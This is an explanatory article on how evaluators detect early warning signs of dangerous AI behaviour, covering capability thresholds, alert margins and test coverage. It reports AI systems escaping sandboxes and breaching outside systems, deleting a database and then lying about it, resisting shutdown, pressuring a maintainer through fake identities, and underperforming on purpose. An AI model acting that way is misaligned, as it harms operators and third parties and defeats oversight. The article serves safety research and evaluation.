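# Early warning signs of dangerous AI behaviour: how evaluators look for trouble before harm occurs

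## What counts as an early warning sign

An early warning sign of dangerous AI behaviour is an observation that suggests serious harm is more likely, made while there is still time to act. It can be a test score, such as a model's success rate at breaking into practice computer networks, or a passage of written reasoning in which a model plans to hide what it has done. It can also be a log entry showing that an agent (an AI model that takes many steps towards a goal using tools such as a browser or a command line) reached a server it had no permission to reach. AI companies look for these signs in their own models. Government bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, and independent evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, also look for them.

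Evaluators have to look for warning signs because developers don't program a model's abilities directly. The model acquires them from data during training, and its developers find out what it can do by testing it. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) warned in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* that a developer could produce a model with skills in deception, hacking or weapons design without intending to.

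### Where in a model's life a sign can appear

Frontier models are those at or near the leading edge of capability. Before the main training run for a new one, the developer trains smaller experimental models, and it can also study its earlier models. Shevlane and colleagues were referring to these weaker models when they wrote of "early warning signs". A small model may show the beginnings of a trait that the planned, larger one will have in full. If models get better at misleading people with each increase in size, the developer can extrapolate from that trend. Shevlane and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't work for abilities that emerge only at large scale, because the smaller models show no trend.

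In the main training run, usually called pre-training, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection. In post-training, the developer then refines the model for particular kinds of task and trains it to follow instructions and refuse some requests. Capability gains increasingly come from this later stage, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of an international scientific assessment. A test at the end of pre-training can therefore understate what the finished model can do. Testing only the finished model can also miss capabilities, because post-training for safety can hide what the underlying model can do. For that reason, Shevlane and colleagues recommended tests throughout development.

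Before release, the developer's staff, and often outside evaluators, test the model for dangerous abilities and behaviour. By then, employees may already be using it to write code and run experiments. The 2023 paper's section on deployment has only one sentence on this internal deployment, suggesting that it too could require testing beforehand. Warning signs have since appeared during internal deployment. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), a commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, describes an OpenAI model in internal use that spent about an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox, the sealed-off environment in which it was running. The model did this to post a contribution on a public code site, although its instructions allowed it to post results only to the company's Slack.

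Release exposes the model to far more people and situations than any test can cover. People find new uses for it, and the developer may later connect it to new tools. Signs that appear after release can still be early warnings for the model's successor, though they come late for the model itself.

### Incidents, hazards and near misses

The most widely used terms for things that go wrong with AI come from the OECD, an intergovernmental body. *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event, or series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm may be to people's health, the running of critical infrastructure, human rights and other legal protections, property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that "could plausibly lead" to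 such an incident. The two definitions cover the same harms and differ only in whether the harm has happened.

In a 2025 incident, an AI coding assistant deleted a company's live database although its operators had repeatedly told it to change nothing. It then generated more than 4,000 fake user records and falsely told the operators that they could not restore the data (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, *AI Loss of Control Risk*, 2026). An AI system that breaks into a real computer system also causes an incident, even if nobody can show further damage, because the intrusion itself violates the owner's rights.

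A near miss is an event that could have led to serious harm but didn't, either because someone stopped it or by luck. In 2026 an agent under test at the UK's AI Security Institute tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and created fake online identities to pressure its maintainer, who saw through the attempt and declined the code. Perset and Aranda count near misses as hazards, along with elements of a system's design, training and operating context. For example, a test network mistakenly left connected to the internet is a hazard even before any model uses it.

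A precursor is a capability, behaviour or event that normally comes before a given harm or forms part of the path to it. An agent in a sandbox must escape before it can attack an outside company, so the escape is a precursor of the attack. An incident can also be an early warning sign. The deleted database was an incident for the company that owned it, and it may also be a warning of worse, because the assistant concealed its error from the people who could have corrected it. This case is a reason to look for others like it, but a single case cannot show that minor incidents can foreshadow serious failures of control, although Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that it "proves" this.

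The boundaries are harder to draw when the event takes place in a test. In an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, models worked through a list of maths problems and learned partway that asking for the next problem would set off a script to shut them down. Some of them got round the script and carried on. This was not an incident, since it harmed nobody. Nor does it fit the idea of a near miss very well, because a model that answers a few extra maths problems in a sandbox was never close to causing serious harm. The OECD's *AI Models Defy Shutdown*, an entry in its public monitor of AI incidents, classes reports of this and similar behaviour as a hazard, on the ground that refusing to shut down could plausibly lead to harm. (An AI system wrote that explanation, and the OECD does not treat the monitor's entries as its official view.)

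In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) doubts that the result is also a warning sign of models escaping human control. He accepts that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations. But the models had a task to finish, no reason to think that shutdown would do more than interrupt it, and nothing of value at stake. A team at Google DeepMind also eliminated the resistance in three leading models by giving clearer instructions. Thorstad therefore reads the experiment mainly as a lesson in how to word a shutdown request. Newer tests fit that reading less well. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that models disabled the shutdown of other models even though their prompts did not stress the importance of finishing a task.

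The behaviour still counts as a hazard despite this dispute, because an agent that wrongly ranks its task above an order to stop could do damage in a real system, whatever the reason for the mistake. But a great many observations meet the standard of "could plausibly lead to harm", so meeting it is not enough to make an observation an early warning.

### Capability, propensity and opportunity

The idea that testing models could work as an early warning system took shape in 2023 in a paper by Shevlane and colleagues. The paper had 21 authors from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, universities and non-profit groups, and its lead author introduced it in a public post entitled *An early warning system for novel AI risks* (Shevlane, 2023). The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, had already tested whether GPT-4 and Claude could copy themselves and keep themselves running. The paper added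 a general scheme aimed at extreme harm, which it defined as damage on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, or a comparable disruption of the political order.

The scheme divides evaluations into two kinds. Dangerous capability evaluations test what a model can do when it tries, or when testers make it try. The capabilities the paper lists include hacking, deception, help with weapons, long-range planning and the ability to tell a test from real use. Alignment evaluations test what a model is inclined to do, which evaluators now often call its propensity. Here evaluators look for behaviour such as pursuing goals that neither the developer nor the user supplied, resisting shutdown, or colluding with other AI systems against human interests.

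Harm requires both a dangerous capability and the inclination to use it. A model may be able to write a computer virus but never do so unless someone asks, while another may be prone to deceive its users but too clumsy to succeed. The inclination can also come from a person, such as a criminal with access to a capable and obedient model. This is one reason for the paper's rule of thumb, which is to treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it is misaligned (inclined towards goals its developers did not intend).

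A second reason for making that assumption is that propensity is much harder to measure than capability. A single break-in to a test network shows that a model can do it, but no number of well-behaved test runs shows that it never will in some setting nobody tried. Shevlane and colleagues give the example of a model that says it does not object to being shut down, which reveals little about what it would do with a real chance to prevent it. Capability tests can mislead too, usually by understating what a model can do. GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that it performed significantly better when prompted to reason in steps.

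Harm also requires opportunity, meaning access to a target, permissions that allow the action, and safeguards too weak to stop it. The 2023 paper covers this mostly outside its two kinds of evaluation, by recommending that risky models be isolated and monitored and by listing factors beyond the AI system among the limits of testing. Events in 2026 made opportunity more prominent. The Institute for Security and Technology examined cases in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic took unauthorised actions against real systems during tests, and found the same enabling conditions in all of them: some safety classifiers (programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs for misuse) were off, nobody was monitoring the agents in real time, and there was some route to the internet.

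In Anthropic's cases, the prompts had told Claude that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. An engineer could have found that error by checking the network, but no test of Claude's skills or inclinations would have revealed it. The institute's list is limited as evidence because it comes only from cases that went wrong. Anthropic found unauthorised access in six of the 141,006 evaluation runs it reviewed. Without knowing how many of the other runs had the same weaknesses, we cannot say how strongly those weaknesses predict a breach.

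One practical advantage of watching opportunity is that people can usually change it faster than they can retrain a model. They do not fully control it, though. OpenAI's models reached the AI company Hugging Face by finding a previously unknown software flaw and breaking out of an isolated environment. A sufficiently capable model can create its own opportunity, so anyone who judges a model safe because its developer has confined it is relying partly on an estimate of what the model can do.

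### Indicators and indications

During the Cold War, US intelligence analysts listed in advance the developments that might come before an attack, such as troop deployments and build-ups of equipment. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, at the Institute for Security and Technology, adapt this method to loss of control, in which AI systems act outside effective human control and regaining that control is hard or impossible.

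The paper's central distinction is between an indicator, which is a behaviour that would be worrying if a system showed it, and an indication, which is documented evidence that the behaviour is occurring. For example, "Agents obtain resources beyond what their operators authorised" is an indicator, and an analyst can write it down before any agent has done so. A log that shows an agent using stolen credentials is an indication. The paper proposes seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised resource acquisition, pursuit of a wrongly learned goal, and gradual drift in a model's behaviour. It also grades indications into warning levels.

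Writing the indicators first helps engineers know what to record, and it commits an organisation to a view of what would be alarming before it has a product launch to protect. The approach is less helpful in settling what an indication means. Evidence from laboratory experiments counts as well as evidence from real use, so an indication shows that a behaviour happens under some conditions, perhaps only in a laboratory.

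They also include some doubtful indications. One is a study that found security flaws in about 12 percent of more than 7,700 files of AI-generated code, which they interpret as models pursuing the wrong goal. But incompetence would produce the same flaws, and Shevlane and colleagues had deliberately set it aside as a different problem that ordinary tests of accuracy and reliability handle better. Insecure code does real damage, but it is weak evidence that AI systems are slipping out of control.

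### Three tests of a sign

An observation is useful as a warning only if it is informative, it comes early enough, and somebody knows what to do about it. Even a well-documented and alarming observation can fail to meet these conditions. A household smoke alarm normally meets all three, but it can fail any one of them separately.

A sign is informative if it is more common when the danger is real than when it is not. In symbols, the ratio

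P(sign | danger) / P(sign | no danger)

has to be greater than 1, and the larger it is, the more the sign is worth. For smoke in a hallway the ratio is high, since most house fires produce smoke and most evenings without a fire do not. Mount the alarm above the toaster and the ratio falls, because now it sounds at breakfast as well. Before long someone takes the battery out. (How worried to be when it does sound depends also on how common fires are to begin with.)

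The insecure code is a weak warning sign of loss of control, because one would expect to find it in harmless and dangerous models alike. The dispute over the shutdown experiment is also about how much more often dangerous models show the behaviour than harmless ones. If a harmless model with muddled instructions bypasses the shutdown script as often as a dangerous one would, testers can learn little from the result about which kind of model they have.

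Even an accurate warning sign helps only if it leaves enough time to respond before the harm occurs. The same smoke alarm can be early enough for a healthy adult on the ground floor and too late for a parent with two small children on the third. With AI, the lead time, which is the interval between the first usable sign and the harm, depends heavily on the stage at which the sign appears. A worrying trend in small experimental models may leave months before the large model exists. A strange command in the log of a running agent may leave minutes, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues caution that AI systems can act faster than people can respond.

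A smoke alarm also relies on the people in the house knowing to leave and phone for help, and on a fire brigade to take the call. A visitor who doesn't know what the beep means may well go back to sleep.

Developers can respond in several ways to warning signs that appear before release. Shevlane and colleagues list studying why the problem arose, changing the training method and training a weaker model instead, and they say that sufficiently concerning results should delay or pause a training run. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) describes how developers also layer safeguards across training, deployment and later monitoring, so that the failure of one does not necessarily lead to harm.

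There is much less preparation for a system that is already acting outside human control. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* reports that researchers have identified warning signs but the risk remains unaddressed. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, finds extensive work on prevention but very little on what to do when prevention fails. The Institute for Security and Technology rehearsed a loss-of-control emergency at a fictional AI company in April and June 2025 and concluded that existing monitoring and response lagged well behind what current models could do.

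## Capability thresholds and the margin below them

One way to make sure somebody acts on a warning is to decide in advance what counts as one. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer commits to stronger safeguards, ideally before any of its models reaches that level. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, describes this promise as an if-then commitment: if a model has capability X, mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or further development if necessary. For example, if a model could walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the developer would have to make sure ordinary users could not easily get that help.

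Deciding in advance matters because some safeguards take a long time to build. Karnofsky's examples include stopping users from wording prompts to get around a model's refusals and protecting its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from well-resourced thieves. A company that waits for proof of danger before starting either may well finish too late.

### From a harm to a score

To set a threshold, a developer describes a harm, works out what ability a model would need to cause it, chooses a test as a proxy for that ability, and picks the score at which the developer will act. In biology, the harm might be an epidemic started by someone with no scientific training, and the ability would be guiding that person through every stage of the work. Nobody can safely test that directly, so evaluators ask the model written questions or have it coach people through harmless laboratory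 tasks of similar difficulty.

Karnofsky proposes criteria for choosing which harms and capabilities to set thresholds for. The threat must be plausible and the potential damage very high. He looks for a non-trivial likelihood of a catastrophe that costs society more than $100 billion, or a substantial likelihood of one that costs more than $10 billion. The safeguards must also be difficult to implement, because a developer can apply an easy fix as soon as the risk looks at all likely, without needing a threshold. The capability should also be one that might arrive fairly soon. These criteria exclude many harmful capabilities. For example, a model skilled at fraud could do damage, but early cases might lead banks to improve their detection before losses grew that large.

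He ends up with six candidates, which he calls tripwires:

- advising a non-expert on producing and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon
- enabling a moderately resourced state programme to deploy far more damaging weapons of that kind
- making professional persuasion dramatically more cost-effective
- dramatically improving the cyber operations of a moderately resourced state programme
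- dramatically speeding up the discovery or exploitation of valuable new software flaws
- automating or dramatically accelerating AI research itself

Karnofsky also uses the last of these, AI research, as a proxy for the many separate risks that would come from AI able to do research on its own in many fields. He calls the whole list a sketch, but he gives reasons for it, whereas he notes that the companies had published their thresholds without explaining how they arrived at them.

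In 2024 most evaluations set tasks much easier than the harmful one, such as answering questions about chemical and biological weapons. These tests are mainly useful for ruling out a dangerous capability. If a model cannot answer the questions, it is very unlikely to be able to coach an amateur through making such a weapon, which can reassure its developer for now. If it can answer them, the developer learns little, because coaching is so much harder that a model well below the threshold is almost as likely to pass the test as one above it.

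As a remedy, Karnofsky proposes a limit eval, the hardest test of a capability that anyone could in principle run within a year or so. In biology, a model would have to guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making a weapon. Such a test is slow and expensive, but it can guide the design of cheaper ones. A cheaper test is useful if a model would have to pass it to pass the limit eval. A model that passed the limit eval might still be unable to cause harm in the real world, but nobody would have a practical way to find out, and Karnofsky argues that the developer should act as if the model probably had the capability.

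A randomised trial published in February 2026 came fairly close to a limit eval. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues had 153 novices attempt laboratory tasks that together modelled producing a virus from its genetic material. One group could use AI models and the other had only the internet. Models were already scoring well on written biology tests, but only 5.2 percent of the AI group completed the workflow, against 6.6 percent of the internet group. This is a difference of about one person, too small to be meaningful. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, and a pooled estimate put its advantage on a typical task at about 1.4 times, with a range from 0.74 (which would mean the AI made things worse) to 2.62.

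The trial shows that a model's strong scores on written tests don't guarantee that it will help much in the lab. It can't rule out a meaningful benefit, because so few people finished in either group that even a doubling of that number could have gone unnoticed. The trial also tested mid-2025 models with complete beginners, so newer models or people with a little training might have produced a different result.

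### What the thresholds measure

The companies' thresholds for biology were similar when Karnofsky compared their wording at the end of 2024. Google DeepMind's "critical capability level" was the ability to significantly help a non-expert develop known biological threats, compared with other means. OpenAI's threshold covered "meaningfully improved assistance" to anyone with basic training in a relevant field, and models that could enable an expert to develop a new kind of threat. Anthropic's was the ability to substantially increase the risk of deliberately caused catastrophe, compared with what people could already get from sources such as search engines and textbooks. Words like "significantly" and "substantially" are imprecise enough that two evaluators could run the same test on the same model and honestly disagree about whether it had crossed the threshold.

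The companies have revised their frameworks since then. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had two levels. A model at the High level could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI said it would have safeguards in place before deploying one. A model at the Critical level could open up new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI would need safeguards during development. Google DeepMind kept its critical capability levels and added alert thresholds below them. Anthropic's policy now includes a threshold for AI research, which is reached when AI speeds up the company's research enough to produce two years of progress in one year.

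A numerical threshold is easier to check than one that relies on an adverb, but this one describes the pace of a whole company, so evaluators can't measure it by testing a single model. The threshold can also change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updates to two of the company's thresholds since its previous report, one for automated AI research and one for new biological and chemical weapons. Revising thresholds is reasonable while the science is young, but it makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether a model has stayed below a threshold or the threshold has moved.

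All of these differ from a risk threshold, which limits expected harm rather than ability. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) discusses a proposal of this kind by Koessler and colleagues, who would estimate a model's risk from data on actual harms and treat anything above a set level as intolerable. A risk threshold is closer to what people care about. It takes account of safeguards and of how many people would try to misuse the model, which a capability threshold leaves out. But there is little data on harms that have mostly not happened yet, so the paper works with capability thresholds.

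A compute threshold is less directly tied to harm but much easier to apply. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has capabilities serious enough to pose systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A regulator can apply that rule without testing the model, and a developer can tell before training starts whether the model will exceed the limit. But models can improve for reasons other than compute. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast as before, and it was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. A threshold based on compute alone would have missed that change.

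### The alert margin

Models improve between tests, and a test may miss part of what a model can do. If the only warning is set at the capability threshold, the developer may discover that a model has already passed that threshold. To address this, Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds, which are lower scores on its early-warning tests that flag when a model may reach a critical capability level before the next round of testing.

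How much lower should the alarm be? Suppose that ability doubles every d months and that tests run every T months. Between one test and the next, ability grows by a factor of

g = 2^(T/d)

For the length of task that models can complete, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives a doubling time of roughly four months. With a test every six months, g is 2^(6/4), or about 2.8. Now suppose that better elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's best performance, could raise the measured result by a further factor e of 1.5. The worst case is a model that scores just under the alarm. Its true ability on that day may be 1.5 times its score, and by the next test its successor may be 2.8 times as able again. To keep the result below the threshold, the alarm has to be no higher than

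threshold / (g × e) = threshold / (2.83 × 1.5) ≈ 0.24 × threshold

So the alarm must be set at about 24 percent of the threshold. If a developer considered a model dangerous once it could complete hacking tasks that take a skilled person 40 hours, it would need to sound the alarm once the model could complete tasks that take a little over 9 hours.

The alarm level depends heavily on the assumptions. With tests every three months, it could rise to about 40 percent of the threshold. If ability doubled every three months and the tests still ran every six, it would have to fall to 17 percent. The calculation also allows no time to respond. A developer that needs three months after the test that triggers the alarm to put its safeguards in place has to allow for nine months of growth instead of six, which lowers the alarm level to 14 percent.

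It also assumes that ability is measured on a scale where "twice as much" means something. Hours of work are roughly such a scale, but the percentage of exam questions a model gets right is not. A model that scores 24 percent does not have 24 percent of the ability needed to score 100. A developer with only exam scores would first have to find out how they relate to performance on the harmful task, and the biology trial suggests that this relation can be loose.

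The least safe assumption is probably that capabilities grow smoothly and the elicitation gap stays constant. A much larger training run can cause a sudden jump in ability, and then a fixed schedule is a poor way to decide when to test. The elicitation gap could also widen unnoticed if models began to underperform on purpose.

A low alarm can also make the developer pay for safeguards, or hold back a product, long before it needs to. If the elicitation was complete, a model that has just reached the alarm is still more than two doublings short of the threshold, which is over eight months away at this pace. If alarms repeatedly come this early, the developer's managers may start treating them as a formality.

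### Smaller steps below the threshold

A single alarm does not show how a model is approaching the danger. Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025), a summary of two papers by the London-based evaluator, proposes breaking a dangerous capability down into the smaller skills a model needs first, and arranging them along a gradient from basic abilities to those close to an unacceptable risk. Apollo calls these skills precursory capabilities, and describes them as "but for" skills because a certain action would be impossible without them. The summary uses the example of scheming, in which a model covertly pursues a goal that its developer or user did not intend.

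A company could attach safeguards to each step of the gradient, so that its precautions increased with the danger. It could also tell government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute as soon as it found that a model had reached a step, before deployment. Those bodies would handle the information more strictly the closer the step was to the unacceptable end, and would alert one another. Apollo also wants developers to agree on a common set of steps, since a warning from one company means little to another if each uses its own gradient.

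The weak point is the claim that a skill is indispensable, because whether a skill is necessary depends on the model's environment as well as on the model. Claude needed no skill at escaping from a sandbox to reach real systems, because Anthropic's configuration error had left them accessible. Yet that skill looks like a good precursory capability for an attack on an outside company. The absence of a precursor is therefore less reassuring than the "but for" definition suggests, although its appearance is still worth knowing about.

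### The chance of catching a crossing

The alert margin uses a fixed factor for test error. But a set of tests may miss a given ability, and Bova and colleagues model the chance that the tests detect it. They place every danger on a single scale, y. A model's true level of danger at time t is y_t, which nobody observes, and the threshold is y*. The evaluators' estimate, ŷ, is the highest level at which any test has detected the ability. The function r(y) describes how sensitive the tests are at each level. The higher it is, the more likely they are to detect a danger of that severity if it is there.

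Once a model has passed the threshold, the probability that the evaluators notice is

P(ŷ ≥ y*) = 1 − exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y* to y_t

The integral adds up the tests' sensitivity between the threshold and the model's true level. If there are no good tests in that range, the integral and the chance of detection both stay near zero. If there are some, the chance of missing the crossing falls exponentially as the model moves further beyond the threshold. That chance never reaches zero, so no fixed margin gives complete protection.

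In an illustrative example, Bova and colleagues use a scale from 0 to 10 with the threshold at 5 and compare a strong set of tests with one a quarter as sensitive. If danger rises by one unit per time step, the strong set detects the crossing after half a step on average and the weak set after one and a half steps. The weak set misses the crossing altogether a little under 10 percent of the time. This rate is low for such weak tests because they cover the whole scale evenly.

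Next, they suppose the evaluators never built good tests for the most severe dangers, so sensitivity drops to 0.1 from level 6 upwards. The strong set still misses only about one crossing in ten, because it has one well-tested unit just above the threshold. The weak set now misses four in ten. (Its sensitivity of 0.5 over one unit and 0.1 over the next four adds up to 0.9, and exp(−0.9) is about 0.41.) If the threshold is in the poorly tested region, both sets miss the crossing more than 80 percent of the time.

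If evaluators instead put all their effort into tests for severe dangers, good tests just above the threshold would show when a model crossed it, but until then the evaluators would have badly underestimated the models and might be unprepared. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend splitting investment between tests near the current frontier and tests for more severe dangers.

The numbers are illustrative, and the model leaves out some of the hardest problems. It puts hacking, deception and weapons skills on a single scale. It assumes no false alarms, so a test for a danger beyond the AI's true level always comes back negative. It lists deliberate underperformance as a barrier to testing but doesn't include it in the equations. Still, the main result doesn't depend on the exact figures. Catching a crossing depends most on how well the tests cover the region just above the threshold, where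 a young field is likely to have the fewest tests.

Some of the barriers that Bova and colleagues discuss would undermine even perfect tests. Competition pushes companies to spend on releasing products sooner. Staff on a deadline may dismiss a first warning as a false positive and then spend their remaining effort justifying the dismissal. A company may also report only the risk that remains after it applies safeguards, so a highly capable model appears to pose little danger.

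### The cyber thresholds in 2026

Events in 2026 roughly show how much warning a threshold can provide. In February, OpenAI treated a new model as High in cybersecurity for the first time, giving GPT-5.3-Codex that rating as a precaution. In April, a model completed a network-attack range at the UK's AI Security Institute, a practice network used to measure how far a model can take an intrusion. The evaluation runs in which Anthropic's models got into real organisations also date back to April, though Anthropic disclosed them only at the end of July. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. On 1 September, OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level.

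OpenAI's High classification came about five months before the breach, and its first Critical classification came about seven weeks after it. The attack range provided hardly any warning of Anthropic's intrusions, which began at about the same time. Five months is long enough to fix many sandboxes. But a classification of one company's model does not oblige another company to act, and even within OpenAI it could help only if it led to the right precautions.

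Astra was the first model OpenAI classified as Critical, so none of its models can have had that classification in July. This doesn't prove that OpenAI misjudged them, because its 2025 definition of Critical in cybersecurity required a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. A break-in at one AI company falls short of that. Evidently, a model can do real damage while still below the top threshold.

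The more serious mismatch was in the safeguards that the High level triggered. OpenAI had tied them to deployment, where the main fear is that a customer will misuse the model. The agents that reached Hugging Face were being tested inside the company, and nobody was misusing them. So the February classification was a correct warning about ability, but the precautions attached to it were mostly aimed at misuse by customers.

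### Has Anthropic crossed its research threshold?

Anthropic's threshold for AI research addresses a slower danger. If AI speeds up the making of better AI, each new model arrives sooner, and people have less time to check it before it helps build the next one. By the time it reaches the threshold, Anthropic plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its own AI development, as Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a podcast episode from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, explains. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement.)

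In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought more likely to be too high than too low, but added that exceeding two overall seemed plausible. METR, which had access to the private version, calculated from its figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed what METR calls their early warning threshold.

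Anthropic's next published figure was lower. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports in his newsletter, thezvi, that the system card released with Claude Opus 5.5 in September put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. That is consistent with the earlier figure of about 2, but it doesn't show whether Anthropic had crossed a line at 2.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, provided the fullest evidence. METR had spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 key staff. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines benchmark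 scores. Since October 2025 the index had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

The philosopher Toby Ord interprets the same scores differently. According to Rodriguez, he argues that Anthropic's Mythos model came from a much larger training run, and that such runs usually bring a one-off jump. After allowing for that jump, he estimates that progress has been only about 1.4 times as fast. His figure lies outside METR's confidence interval, but this doesn't refute it, because the interval covers uncertainty about the slope only if the data show a change of slope, which Ord doubts.

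Later models should help to settle the matter, because scores would return to climbing at the old rate after a single jump but would keep climbing at the faster rate if progress had really accelerated. Mowshowitz grants that a jump at Mythos followed by ordinary progress was a fair reading of the public models, but argues that it no longer fits once the graph includes Anthropic's newer, unreleased ones. There are only three of those, and outsiders cannot test them. Rodriguez also relays a reply from the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who says the scores were never METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic did not redact.

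That reply may be correct, but readers cannot check it. METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. His agreement is some evidence for those conclusions, since Anthropic had reason to prefer the lower number.

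Staff estimates of their own productivity are much weaker evidence. The Indian Express reports that in informal polls and interviews, users of the most capable internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. If that translated directly into progress, Anthropic would be far past a factor of 2. Either people overestimate how much AI helps them, or the work it speeds up is not what holds research back, or both.

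Anthropic's threshold applies to acceleration caused by AI, and METR's best guess, according to Rodriguez, is that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the speed-up. On the simplest way of dividing the credit, 80 percent of a doubling is a factor of 1.8, just under the threshold of 2. Other ways of dividing it would give other answers, and because the plausible range for the total speed-up is 1.3 to 3, nobody can measure AI's share closely enough to distinguish 1.8 from 2. An alert margin exists for this kind of uncertainty, so a company that meant to have its safeguards ready at 2 should have been acting on an estimate of 1.97, and probably on one of 1.5.

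Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further than "plausible" and wrote that, on her reading of the report and of Anthropic's policy, the company had already crossed the threshold.

Anthropic adopted that view within days. In a filing of 2 November, ahead of its stock market listing, it had said that it might soon reach the threshold but had not identified any current model as past it. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, citing TechCrunch, adds that the company admitted it had not always recognised a significant acceleration immediately and might not in future. By 10 November, Anthropic had updated its filing to treat the threshold as reached, according to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, a Romanian news report that draws on Gizmodo. Playtech explains that the policy applies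 when Anthropic's specialists observe or anticipate a doubling of the pace, and that the company's decision reflects both what it has seen so far and what it expects of its next models.

The open dispute is therefore about when Anthropic crossed the threshold. METR interprets the benchmark scores as showing that the faster pace began around October 2025, about 13 months before the company declared the threshold reached, although METR thinks causes other than AI played a large part at first. Some delay is unavoidable with this kind of threshold, because it takes several models to tell a faster trend from a lucky release. But the safeguards were supposed to be ready by the time Anthropic crossed the threshold, and Rodriguez reports that when the company announced the crossing, it said only that it was evaluating the implications.

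## Low scores from capable models

A capability threshold gives useful warning only if test scores are close to what a model can do, and evaluators can easily score a model too low. A model that fails a test might pass with different instructions, better tools or more time. A test result is therefore only a lower bound on capability, and the model may be able to do much more. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that current testing methods cannot establish an upper bound, because evaluators have no principled way to tell when they have drawn out a model's full capability.

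A model can score below its ability for three main reasons. The evaluators may have failed to draw out the ability. The test may be broken, or its tasks may be too short to show the ability's full extent. The model may also have deliberately performed below its ability.

### Drawing the ability out

The easiest form of elicitation is to change the prompt, as researchers did with GPT-3. Evaluators can also improve the scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and returns their results to it. Barnett and Thiergart describe a 2024 case in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5 percent of the buffer overflows (a type of memory flaw) in a security benchmark. With a new scaffold, the same model exploited 71 percent on the first try and all of them when allowed several.

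Another method is to let the model work for longer. Evaluators usually stop a run once the model has used a set number of tokens, which are the words or pieces of words that models read and write. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) raised that limit for six models released between May 2025 and March 2026, and let them submit answers repeatedly. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, raising the limit from the usual 64,000 tokens to 5 million increased scores by an average of 11.9 percentage points. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, raising it from 1 million to 10 million increased scores by 11.7 points, though the researchers used only 12 problems.

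Part of the gain on the exam came from having more tries. McFadyen and colleagues counted a question as solved if any of a model's submissions was right. The gain was 15.5 points when they told the models whether each answer was correct, and 8.3 when they didn't. Whether such feedback is realistic depends on the danger being tested for. A hacker usually finds out quickly whether an attack has worked, so a hacking test can fairly give a model the same information. But someone following a model's advice in a biology lab may wait weeks to learn that it was wrong.

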